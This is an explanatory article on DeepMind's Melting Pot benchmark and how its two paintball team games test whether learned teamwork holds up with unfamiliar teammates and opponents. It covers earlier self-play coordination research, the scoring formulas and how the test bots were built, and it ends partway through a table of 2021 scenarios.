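# Melting Pot's team games: how learned teamwork fares with unfamiliar teammates and opponents

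## Before 2021: why teamwork learned in self-play may fail with strangers

Melting Pot is a suite of tests for computer-controlled players, called agents, that learn to play games in groups. The AI laboratory DeepMind released it in 2021 and expanded it in 2022. Researchers train a group of agents together in a game, then score them in the same game after replacing some of them with players the others have never met. Some of the games are played between teams, mainly two paintball games with four players a side. Researchers can use these team games to test whether agents that have learned to work together can still do so when their teammates or opponents change.

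Researchers had reasons to doubt it well before the suite appeared. The reasons come from how such agents learn.

### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more total reward. For example, a paintball agent that earns a point for each captured flag will gradually do more of whatever tended to come before a capture.

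This training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on what the agent has seen and done so far. If an opponent is straight ahead, the policy might give an 80 percent chance of firing, 15 percent of stepping aside and 5 percent of retreating. Even when the policy no longer changes, the agent can still respond to events within a game. For example, if a teammate runs for the flag, the agent may become more likely to stay back and defend, but only if something in training rewarded that response.

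In multi-agent training, several agents learn in the same game at the same time. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls the simplest version independent reinforcement learning. Each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, so a defender trained this way treats a teammate who always attacks up the left side as a fixed part of the map, like a wall.

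In self-play, agents train only with and against agents from their own population. For example, the same eight agents might fill both paintball teams in every training game.

Two more terms describe who gets the reward. With a shared team reward, every member of a team receives the same amount, so a defender who never touches the flag earns as much from a capture as the player who carried it home. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. For example, a capture might be worth plus one to the red team and minus one to the blue. A team game can combine a shared reward within each team with a zero-sum contest between teams.

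### How partners come to depend on each other's habits

In an invented game, two agents start at opposite ends of a corridor and have to run past each other. Each keeps to its own left or its own right. If both make the same choice, they pass and earn one point each. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing.

At first both agents choose at random and pass half the time. Then, by chance, the first agent starts keeping left on 52 percent of its runs. Its partner now earns 0.52 points on average by keeping left and 0.48 by keeping right, so the learning algorithm shifts the partner slightly towards the left. Keeping left then gives the first agent a higher average score too. Each agent's shift reinforces the other's until both keep left every time, although nothing in the game favored left at the start.

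A second pair, trained separately, may settle on keeping right instead. Both pairs have a perfect score, but a new pair made of one agent from each collides in every run.

The mixed pair may fail because the agents' conventions clash, or because neither agent has had much practice with a blocked corridor, since its own partner stopped blocking the way early in training. An agent with more experience of collisions might have stepped aside. Varied practice could fix this second problem without any agreement about left and right.

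Machine learning researchers call this general problem overfitting, which means that a system does well on the cases it trained on, in this case other agents, and badly on new ones. Lanctot and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the same two-agent training run several times, changing only the random numbers it started from. They then compared the combined scores of pairs that had learned together with those of pairs drawn from different runs.

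One of their games was laser tag, in which an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. On one small map, the combined score fell from 30.44 with the familiar partner to 20.03 with an unfamiliar one, a loss of 34 percent. On a map where the agents could see less, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, or 72 percent. The scores fell even though the unfamiliar partners had trained with the same algorithm in the same game. The loss was only 0.3 percent in a game of collecting apples and 2.2 percent in one where both agents had to reach a destination. The researchers presume that those games did not require coordination.

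This result suggests that agents can come to depend on an opponent's habits as well as a helper's, although laser tag has no teams, so the result is not strictly about teamwork. The paper also offers some evidence that variety helps. When Lanctot and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single learning partner, the losses on those two maps dropped to 5.5 and 15 percent.

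### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both players 20 points. They designed five kitchens, including some so cramped that the cooks easily bump into each other and one where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

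The researchers trained one set of agents in self-play, a second in a population of three agents that practiced with each other, and a third with a stand-in for a human partner. To make the stand-in, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a model on half of the recordings to copy the players' moves. They used the other half to build a separate model for testing, so that the third set of agents would not be tested with its own practice partner.

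The agents from self-play and from the small population did very well with partners like themselves. With the test model they did much worse, and struggled to match an agent trained only to imitate people. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the test model, itself an imitation of a human player, was a weaker cook than the agents' usual partners. But agents trained with the test model scored far higher with it, so its weakness cannot explain the whole drop.

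The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human stand-in scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), though the effect was weaker than in simulation. The researchers excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person was not trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agents narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06), while the advantage over the population-trained agents remained.

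Carroll and colleagues also described a failure that closely resembles the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents tended to stick to either clockwise or counterclockwise movement for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents kept running into them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents had learned to use only one of two pots, and waited at it while the human partner filled the other.

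Some human players worked out these habits and adapted to them. The researchers suspect this is why self-play agents did relatively better with real people than with the test model. The person may therefore be doing much of the coordinating, which a team score doesn't show.

These failures may have come mostly from clashing conventions or mostly from unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that a wider range of practice situations alone would explain their results, but did not rule it out. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later found that unfamiliar situations account for most of the loss when separately trained agents play together in these kitchens.

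### Why opponents may be easier than teammates

Self-play agents can depend heavily on their training partners, yet self-play has produced programs that beat unfamiliar experts at Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these programs succeed against strangers because the reward in these games is zero-sum.

They illustrate the point with a small game tree. In the competitive version, the agent assumes that its opponent will make the best available reply, and picks a branch where that reply leaves it with 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent assumes that its partner will make the right move, and picks a branch where that move earns them 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1 point, the worst result in the tree. An agent that assumes the other player will play well is therefore guaranteed at least the score it expects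 only in the competitive version.

Carroll and colleagues did not test team games, which combine cooperation and competition. One might infer from their argument that unfamiliar teammates should hurt performance more than unfamiliar opponents, but I would not rely on this too heavily. A team is assured of a minimum score against unfamiliar opponents only if training has found a policy that is safe against every opponent, and self-play between two teams of four learning agents does not guarantee that.

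### Ad hoc teamwork and unseen partners

In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged other researchers to build an agent that could cooperate well with teammates it had never practiced with, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. Their model was pick-up soccer, where a good player can join a group of strangers, perhaps without a common language, and quickly find a useful role, such as going in goal if the team has no goalkeeper. In robot soccer at the time, by contrast, a single group of programmers usually built the whole team and could settle each robot's role in advance.

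The paper also proposed a way to compare two candidates. The evaluator draws from a pool of players a team that can reach some minimum score, then removes one member at random. Each candidate fills the gap in turn, with the same teammates and the same task, so the difference in team score reflects the candidate. After many such draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. The result depends on who is in the pool, because a candidate that fits in well with cautious players may do badly with reckless ones.

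A decade later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, took up the narrower question of how designers who cannot consult each other should train agents to cooperate the first time they meet. Unlike ad hoc teammates, these agents have no time to learn about each other during play, but each can assume that its partner was also built to work with strangers.

A simple example is a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, since that earns the most with a familiar partner. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two strangers choosing among them will match only one time in nine. With a stranger, the sensible choice is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one both players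 can single out.

Other-play builds this reasoning into training. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected score when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂, self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over random relabelings φ that leave the game's rules and rewards unchanged, such as shuffling the nine identical levers. The players then no longer benefit from a habit that works only if both happen to use the same labels.

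Other-play needs some asymmetry in the game that agents can use to coordinate. In the corridor, left and right are mirror images and there is no third option, so agents trained with other-play pass each other at most half the time. The designers also have to specify which relabelings leave the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to rely on hints. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the neural network's design and random starting point, and then paired agents from separate runs.

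| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the first row, agents that scored almost 24 with their training partners scored only 2.52 with new ones. The researchers found that one agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner read the same hint as an instruction to play the second. Other-play recovered much of the loss, but so did training agents to predict whether a card was playable, an extra task unrelated to relabeling.

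Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Unlike the weakest agents in the table, this self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but that score was evidently a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

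### No common test set

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained 30 agents together in a 3D version of Capture the Flag, then tested them with and against scripted bots and people. The agents won more often than strong human players. Carroll and colleagues caution that such success may come more from individual skill than from coordination. The work did not produce a shared benchmark.

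At least one paper proposed a standard test. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommended scoring agents on how well they play with a wide range of teammates they had never encountered, after showing the agents ten sample games by those teammates. But the test covered only one card game, which has no opposing side.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) set out to fill this gap in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Researchers in image recognition had long compared their systems on pictures held back from training. Leibo and colleagues wrote that multi-agent research had no broadly accepted test set, and that nobody had yet tried to build a benchmark that prioritized generalization.

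## How Melting Pot turns a training game into a test with strangers

A company that builds self-driving cars cannot know who will share the road with them. Its cars may start out as a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, then become the majority if they sell well. The balance could even shift in a day, for example if a competitor recalled its vehicles.

Leibo and colleagues used this example to explain what they wanted from a population of trained agents. First, the agents should perform well in a range of situations where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Second, they should deal effectively with individuals they never met in training, who may well be human. Third, they should pass a "universalization" test, meaning that things would still go well if everyone behaved as they do. For instance, a car that forces its way in at every junction may save its passenger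 time as long as other drivers give way, but traffic would soon stop if every car in the city did the same.

In *Melting Pot*, the paper announcing the suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of change that a car might face. The physical surroundings can change, as when the light fades or the weather turns, and so can the behavior of other road users. The researchers considered the second kind at least as important and much less studied, so their tests change the players while keeping the game the same.

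### The same game with new players

The paper sums up the method in one line:

Substrate + background population = scenario

A substrate is a game's map, objects, rules and rewards, without the players. The background population is a set of bots that the researchers trained beforehand and held back for testing. A scenario is a test in a substrate where these bots fill some of the player slots and the agents under test, called the focal population, fill the rest.

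Mathematically, a substrate is a partially observable Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, a complete description of where everything is. Each player sees part of that state and picks an action. The game then moves to its next state, and each player receives its own reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions, not on how the game got there.

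"Partially observable" means no player sees everything. In most of the games, an agent sees a picture of the 11-by-11 block of squares around it, with nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. A paintball agent therefore can't see an opponent two rows behind it. Nobody tells the agents the rules either, so they have to play to find out what earns a reward.

Researchers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and with any method. They can even show an agent what its teammates see during training, although it must manage without that information in the test. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the report on the expanded suite, that "anything goes" in training as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. Researchers are comparing training methods, so they run each method on a substrate and count the scores of the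 agents it produces as the method's scores.

The agents never meet the bots before the test, and the agents' policies stay fixed once it starts. They can react to events within a game, but they can't learn from a defeat. Unlike the Hanabi Challenge, Melting Pot offers no sample games played by the new teammates beforehand.

Keeping the bots unseen depends partly on trusting researchers not to train against them. In its instructions for adding a scenario, Google DeepMind tells contributors to save their bots in a folder of the public software, where a researcher could find and train against them. In a 2023 contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), Trivedi, Khan and colleagues used new scenarios for the final tests and withheld both the bots and their code from the entrants.

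### Scoring the trained agents

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal agents in an episode, which is one complete play of the game. To calculate it, the researchers first mark which places belong to focal agents. In a game with N places, they write a list c = (c₁, c₂, …, c_N), where cᵢ is 1 if a focal agent has place i and 0 if a bot has it. If m is the number of focal agents, then

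focal per-capita return = (1/m) × (c₁E[R₁] + c₂E[R₂] + … + c_N E[R_N])

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of the player in place i over an episode. E[Rᵢ] is its expected value, which researchers estimate by averaging over many episodes with newly drawn agents and bots. Multiplying by cᵢ removes the bots' rewards from the sum.

Suppose the eight players in a game earn average returns of 6, 2, 5, 3, 9, 7, 8 and 4. If the first four players are focal agents, then c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and m = 4. The score is (6 + 2 + 5 + 3)/4 = 4, and the bots' returns do not count. If only the first player is a focal agent, then c = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and m = 1, and the same returns give a score of 6/1 = 6.

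The formula gives less information about a single player when teammates share their rewards. In a game between two teams of four, for example, each capture might be worth plus one to every player on the scoring team and minus one to every opponent. If red makes three captures and blue makes one, every red player ends with 2 points and every blue player with minus 2. The focal per-capita return is 2 if all four red players are focal agents. It is also 2 if red has one focal agent and three bots, even if that agent did nothing all game. Because a lone agent's score is its team's score, a researcher who wants to estimate what the agent contributed has to put other candidates in the same place with the same bots, much as Stone and colleagues had proposed for ad hoc teamwork.

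The same example shows why the score leaves out the bots. Red's gains equal blue's losses, so the average over all eight players would always be zero. Agapiou and colleagues give this as a reason not to use the total reward of all players as the main score, though they suggest measuring the effect on the bots separately.

### Residents and visitors

In the car example, the manufacturer did not know whether its cars would be in the majority. Leibo and colleagues reproduce this uncertainty by varying the number of focal agents. A scenario is in resident mode if focal agents outnumber bots and in visitor mode if bots outnumber focal agents. The paper describes scenarios with equal numbers as half-and-half.

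In the game *Clean Up*, for example, seven players collect apples, which stop growing if the nearby river gets too dirty, so someone has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In one resident-mode scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples but never clean. If the focal agents relied on one particular player to clean during training, they may not cope well with these bots.

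Visitor mode more often tests whether an agent can follow other players' customs. In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, players gather resources of three equally good colors and earn a reward when they meet someone who has chosen the same color. In one visitor scenario, one focal agent joins seven bots that all specialize in the same color, so it needs to notice which color they chose and copy them, whatever color its own population preferred.

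A population has to do well in both modes to get a good overall score. Trivedi and colleagues point out that behavior that works for a few agents often fails when many adopt it. For instance, one player who takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm, while a large group doing the same could destroy it. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) later used the two modes to test agents built on language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, and drew on evolutionary game theory to justify the modes. In their account, resident mode tests whether a cooperative majority stays stable when a few players with another strategy arrive, and visitor mode tests whether a minority can adapt to the majority's way of cooperating.

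In team games, the mode does not determine who plays on which side. Four focal agents could play together against four bots, with familiar teammates and unfamiliar opponents, or the eight could form two mixed teams, with strangers on both sides. A lone visitor's teammates and opponents are always strangers. The 2021 paintball tests use only the first and last of these arrangements.

### Why a fixed division of labor does badly

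Melting Pot picks its focal teams almost at random, whereas many human teams assign permanent jobs. A soccer coach who has trained one goalkeeper and ten outfield players would not pick eleven players at random, because the team could end up with no goalkeeper or with several.

Leibo and colleagues define a population as a probability distribution over policies. In their experiments, this distribution gives every trained agent an equal chance of selection. They draw an agent for each focal place independently, so the same agent can fill more than one place.

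Suppose a researcher trains a team of four agents, one that always defends and three that always attack. Each of the four places in the test has a 3/4 chance of going to an attacker, so the chance of drawing no defender is (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent. The team has exactly one defender, as it did in training, only about 42 percent of the time, and two or more in the remaining 26 percent.

The researchers chose this rule because they wanted agents to be generalists who can take on whatever job needs doing. They wrote that division of labor works best in Melting Pot when the players arrange it during the game. For example, an agent might defend if nobody else is defending and attack otherwise. A population is also less vulnerable to the rule if several of its agents are trained for each job. The rule makes more sense for the car manufacturer, which can't choose which of its cars will meet at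 a junction, than for a robot soccer team, whose designers can choose the whole line-up. A low score may therefore mean that the test broke up a team that would have worked well if kept together.

The draws also affect how familiar the focal agents are with each other. In the 2021 experiments, each agent filled exactly one place in every training game, so it never played with a copy of itself. Agapiou and colleagues note that in the tests one agent can fill several places at once. If researchers draw four players with replacement from a population of eight, the chance of at least one duplicate is 1 − (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/8⁴, or about 59 percent, so most of these supposedly familiar teams would include a pairing that never occurred in training. Neither paper estimates the effect of these duplicates, which may be small if all eight agents have learned similar policies.

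### When every player is the same

In the universalization test, Leibo and colleagues draw one policy from the population and put a copy of it in every player's place, with no bots. They connect this to a familiar form of moral reasoning, in which we judge an action by imagining that everyone did it.

The test is good at exposing specialized agents. In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, players get food from two cycles of chemical reactions and must keep both running. Agents trained with OPRE, one of the three learning algorithms in the study, earned an average of 237.9 in self-play and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots. When copies of a single agent filled every place, the average fell to 1.5. The researchers concluded that some of the agents had learned policies that depended on others behaving in a particular way.

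Judging by these figures, random draws also seem to be a much milder test of specialization than universalization is. Several draws from a mixed population will often include more than one kind of specialist, and the bots may supply what is missing. In universalization, all the players are copies of one agent, so they can't make up for each other's gaps.

Leibo and colleagues included universalization mainly to help diagnose failures, and did not present it as a test with strangers. It needs no bots, so a researcher could easily make it part of training. Their results table has no universalization scores for the zero-sum games, which include both paintball games, presumably because the average return would be zero for any policy. Google DeepMind's project page now lists only the first two of the original three aims.

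### How to build a stranger

The researchers wanted many tests, but tests in reinforcement learning take a lot of work to make. Adding a picture to an image recognition test mostly means labeling it, whereas making a new test environment for a single agent takes about as much work as making a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues argued that multi-agent games can reduce this work. The other players are part of an agent's environment, so a designer can make a new test by changing the players and keeping the same game.

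The method would save little work if programmers had to write every bot by hand, so the researchers use reinforcement learning to train most of the bots' behavior, in three steps.

In the first step, specification, the designer decides how a bot should behave and chooses rewards that will produce that behavior. The game's software records events such as one player hitting another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach an extra reward, or pseudoreward, to any of them. For example, a designer who wants an aggressive bot can reward it for every hit. These extra rewards make the bot's task much easier than the focal agents' task, because the focal agents have to work out what to do from the picture on their screen and the game's ordinary rewards.

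A designer can even build a partner with a skill that existing algorithms struggle to learn. In *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, two players can hold a room full of apples only if each guards one of its two entrances. Neither should pick so many apples that they stop growing back. Earlier work had shown that agents rarely learned to trust each other enough to do this, so the researchers penalized some bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Those bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so each guarded the entrance on its own side and left the apples on the other side alone. The bots have no general understanding of trust, but they make good partners for an agent that does.

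The second step is training the bots, which is hard mainly because they will also meet strangers. A bot that has practiced only with other bots may behave oddly with a focal agent, for the same reasons that self-play agents are unreliable. The researchers therefore included some training partners that were likely to resemble the future focal agents. In a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained bots that specialized in rock, paper or scissors alongside "free" bots that learned from the game's normal rewards. They typically left these stand-ins for focal agents out of the final scenario.

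The third step is quality control. The researchers tested each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, usually including some it had not trained with. They rejected any candidate that did not behave as intended.

Some behaviors are too complicated to train with a single set of rewards. One of the *Clean Up* bots, for example, cleans the river only if other players are cleaning. For these cases the researchers built what they call puppets. They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. They then write a short script that sets the goal using rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that goal", while the network handles moving around and reacting to what it sees.

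Inside the network, the current goal determines how to blend several component policies:

π(a|x) = α₁π₁(a|x) + α₂π₂(a|x) + …

Here π(a|x) is the probability of taking action a after observing x, and the weights α₁, α₂ and so on depend on the goal and add up to one. Suppose one component would fire with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If the current goal gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the puppet fires with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The network learns the weights during training, so the designer doesn't have to decide which component serves which goal.

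Once the bots exist, adding another scenario takes very little work. In Google DeepMind's instructions, a scenario's entry contains a description, the name of the substrate, the numbers of focal agents and bots, and a list of bots to draw from. A designer can turn a visitor scenario into a resident one by changing those two numbers.

The first release had about 85 scenarios for 21 games, or roughly four tests per game. Trivedi and colleagues later generated 51 new scenarios for only four games, which also supports the claim that the method takes little work to extend. Leibo and colleagues also expected the tests to improve over time, because researchers could train better bots as learning algorithms improved.

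Someone still has to think of each behavior, find rewards that produce it and check the result. The method also limits the kinds of strangers that agents meet. The second of the original aims allowed for human partners, but every stranger in these scenarios is a bot whose behavior a designer thought of, or at least approved.

### From raw returns to a score between 0 and 1

The games give rewards at very different rates, so a return of 40 could be excellent in one scenario and very poor in another. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained or built two extra agents for comparison.

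The first, the exploiter, trains directly on a single test scenario, which focal agents are not allowed to do. It uses the A3C learning algorithm to maximize its own reward and trains for up to a billion steps. Because it practices with the bots in advance, its return should be a rough upper bound on what a focal agent could achieve. The second, the random agent, always gives every action the same chance, so its return should be a rough lower bound.

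The researchers then rescale the returns on each scenario:

performance score = (R − R_worst)/(R_best − R_worst)

R is the return of the agent being scored, and R_worst and R_best are the lowest and highest returns of any agent on that scenario, including the exploiter and the random agent. If the random agent earns 10, the exploiter 50 and a focal population 30, and no other agent's return falls outside that range, the focal population's performance score is (30 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.5.

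The score is easy to misread when the exploiter is not the best agent. Suppose the random agent earns 0, the exploiter 2, and two focal populations 6 and 10. The better population gets a perfect 1 and the other gets 0.6, even if a skilled player could have earned 100. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores can look artificially high for this reason, and list scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, including some in one of the paintball games.

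An agent with such a large advantage can fail for at least two reasons. If the bots are strong from the start, the exploiter may lose so consistently that it never learns what works. Agents in self-play have an easier time because their opponents also start as beginners and improve at about the same rate. In games that require cooperation, exploiters may also fail because each maximizes only its own reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might give a better upper bound in those games.

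The lower bound has problems too. In one set of cooking scenarios in the 2022 report, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them. In the game *Coins*, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents looked successful by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice to entrants, the 2023 contest's leaderboard had used the intended bounds, with the random agent's return set at 0 and the exploiter's at 1. The actual bounds in the 2022 report were the worst and best returns of any agent tested. The two methods agree on most scenarios but not all, so the contest's organizers recalculated the scores, though they expected no significant change in the rankings. They kept the 2022 returns as fixed reference points, so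 an entrant who beat the best earlier agent could score above 1.

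## The two paintball games and their test line-ups

Melting Pot's two paintball games each put a red team of four against a blue team of four on a grid map. In *Capture the Flag*, players try to steal the other team's flag and carry it home. In *King of the Hill*, they try to hold an area in the middle of the map. Both games have the same rules for moving, shooting and painting, and in the 2021 release their episodes last 1,000 frames.

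### Paint, health and movement

Each player has a beam that hits opponents and also paints the floor in its team's color. The paint affects how many hits a player can survive. By default a player has 2 points of health. The maximum rises to 3 when the player stands on its own team's color and falls to 1 on the rival's. A player whose health drops to 0 leaves the game temporarily.

Players on friendly paint gain the extra health at random, at a rate of 0.05 per frame, so each point takes 20 frames on average. A player down to 1 point needs about 40 frames on its own color to get back to 3, so it stays weak for some time after a fight.

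A simplified duel shows how much the paint can matter. In this duel, each hit removes one point, both players are equally likely to land the next hit, and nobody recovers. On unpainted floor, two players with 2 points each have an even chance of winning. If both are standing on red paint, the red player may have 3 points and the blue player has at most 1. Blue must then land three hits in a row to win, so red's chance of winning is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent.

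Players also cannot walk across the rival's color. If a blue player paints the square under a red player, the red player is stuck until it fires its own beam, which repaints that square and the one in front. Firing takes only one frame, but Leibo and colleagues point out that one frame can be critical when an opponent is close behind.

These rules make paint useful to the whole team. When one red player paints a corridor, all four teammates can move through it and fight better there, while blue players have to repaint it before they can pass. A player can therefore help teammates it never meets. The beam cannot hurt teammates, so a player can fire freely when teammates and opponents are close together.

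Each agent sees only the usual 11-by-11 block of squares, which makes it harder to coordinate. *Paintball*, the documentation for a separate version of the games written for the multi-agent software library PettingZoo, gives the map's size as 184 by 184 pixels. At 8 pixels per square, the map is 23 by 23 squares, so an agent sees at most 121 of the 529 squares, or about 23 percent. It will often have to act without knowing where its teammates are.

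In the PettingZoo version, agents choose among nine actions on each frame. They can do nothing, step in any of four directions, turn left or right, or fire one of two shots. One shot is short and wide, and the other is longer and narrower but requires the agent to stand still for a frame. Shots can break some walls, which opens new routes.

### Capture the Flag

To score in *Capture the Flag*, a player has to carry the rival team's flag back to its own base while its own team's flag is there. If each team is carrying the other's flag, neither can score until it recovers its own. The red player with the blue flag might then wait at its base while its teammates chase the blue player carrying the red flag. Carriers can drop a flag, and a player can return its own team's dropped flag to base by touching it.

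Agents can follow some of this from a distance, because colored tiles around the edge of the map and in its center show which team's flag is at home:

- Red tiles mean that only the red flag is at home, so only red can score.
- Blue tiles mean that only the blue flag is at home, so only blue can score.
- Purple tiles mean that both flags are at home, so either team could score, but neither is close to doing so.

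For example, if the tiles change from purple to red, a red defender can tell that the blue flag has left its base, even if this happened far outside its view. But the agents first have to learn what the colors mean, just as they have to learn the other rules.

Every member of a team receives the same reward for a capture. *Paintball* gives the amounts as +1 for each player on the capturing team and −1 for each opponent. These figures describe the PettingZoo version, but they are consistent with Leibo and colleagues' treatment of the game as zero-sum. An agent's return is then its team's captures minus the other team's. A game with no captures and a game with five on each side both give a return of 0, although the players in the second game are much better at taking flags.

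This reward makes it hard for untrained agents to start learning. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents acting at random rarely capture the flag. Such an agent would have to pick up the flag in the rival's base by chance, carry it back to its own base without losing it, and arrive while its own team's flag is at home. Until an agent does this, every player's total reward is 0, so the learning algorithm has no evidence that any action is better than another.

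To get around this problem, the researchers gave the bots pseudorewards for events that usually come before a capture, and made the capture itself worth more:

| Event during a bot's training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
| Zapping an opponent who is carrying the flag | 2 |
| Returning its own team's dropped flag | 3 |
| Picking up the rival's flag | 5 |
| Capturing the rival's flag | 25 |
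| The rival capturing its team's flag | −25 |

An agent acting at random will hit an opponent or pick up a flag far more often than it completes a capture. Once it has learned to do these things on purpose, it is much more likely to get a flag home, and it can then learn from the larger reward to do so regularly. The test counts only captures, not the pseudorewards.

The extra rewards may also give the bots habits that a perfect player would not have. For example, 25 zaps are worth as much as a capture, so a bot that shoots well could earn a lot in training while mostly ignoring the flag. *Paintball* lists this among the ways teams can go wrong, along with teams that endlessly repaint the same corridor and players who attack alone and keep getting knocked out.

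Agapiou and colleagues suggest that other researchers could use the same rewards to help their own agents start learning. But the focal agents in the 2021 experiments learned from the ordinary reward, so it was harder for them to start learning than it was for the bots they would face. A focal team may therefore lose to the bots because it works poorly with strangers, or because it never learned to capture flags. Its average return in self-play doesn't show which, because that average is always 0 in a zero-sum game.

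### King of the Hill

In *King of the Hill*, a team controls the hill when at least 80 percent of it is in that team's color. Each member of the team earns 1 point for every frame of control. If neither team controls the hill, nobody earns anything. Zapping opponents earns no reward by itself, but it may help a team take or keep the hill. Tiles around the map and in the center turn red or blue to show which team is in control, or purple if neither is.

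Leibo and colleagues describe the controlling team's gain but not the other team's loss. The game can only be zero-sum if the other team loses points, and *Paintball* gives the loss as one point per frame. Published returns of around −990 also point to a loss, because a team that only failed to score would finish with 0. If red holds the hill for 600 frames, blue for 250 and nobody for the other 150, each red player ends with 600 − 250 = 350 points and each blue player with −350.

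Returns can therefore be hundreds of times larger than in *Capture the Flag*, where each capture counts only once. A return of −990 in a game of 1,000 frames means the other team took the hill almost immediately and kept it until nearly the end.

According to Agapiou and colleagues, agents can also start learning this game through self-play with only the ordinary reward. Players who spray paint around the middle of the map may cover the hill by accident. If they do, they earn a point on every frame until their opponents repaint enough of it.

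Holding the hill still calls for some division of labor, because the hill is in a room with more than one entrance and defenders do better if they spread out. Leibo and colleagues list division of labor and coordinating the timing of actions among the skills the two paintball games may require, though they offer the list only as a rough guide.

### Bots that wait at the rival's base

The researchers trained some of the *King of the Hill* bots with the ordinary reward, and these bots tend to spend most of their time near the hill. To produce a different style of play, the researchers trained others with a reward called "zap while in control", which gives a bot 1 point for zapping an opponent out of the game while its own team controls the hill. In the settings given by Agapiou and colleagues, these bots get no reward for holding the hill during training.

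A bot trained this way earns nothing for its zaps unless its team has taken the hill. But the paint stays when the players leave, so they can take the hill and then go looking for opponents. Opponents re-enter play at their base, which probably explains why some of the bots learned spawn camping, a tactic in which players wait inside the rival's base and zap opponents as soon as they appear. The tactic also works under the ordinary reward, since opponents trapped in their base cannot repaint the hill.

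Leibo and colleagues attribute spawn camping to the bots trained with V-MPO, then a relatively new learning algorithm and among the best on many single-agent tests. They also used the older A3C algorithm to train bots with "zap while in control", but do not describe how those bots behaved.

The researchers suggest that a focal team can beat spawn campers by running straight for the hill and capturing it instead of fighting at the base. The bots then have to abandon their positions and hurry back to defend, which leaves them disorganized and easier to beat. Agents may never have needed this response in training if none of their usual opponents camped at the base.

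A lone focal agent on the spawn campers' side should do almost the opposite and follow its teammates to the rival's base, where it should guard the escape route with the fewest teammates nearby. If its teammates are the bots that stay near the hill, it should instead guard the least protected entrance to the hill room. An agent that has learned only one role, such as always defending the hill, would help one group of bots but be of little use to the other.

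### The ten line-ups of 2021

Leibo and colleagues wrote four test scenarios for *Capture the Flag* and six for *King of the Hill*, numbered from zero:

| Game and scenario | Side with focal agents | Opposing side | Reward used to train the bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capture the Flag* 0 | 4 focal agents | 4 A3C bots | Flag pseudorewards |
| *Capture the Flag* 1 | 4 focal agents | 4 V-MPO bots | Flag pseudorewards |
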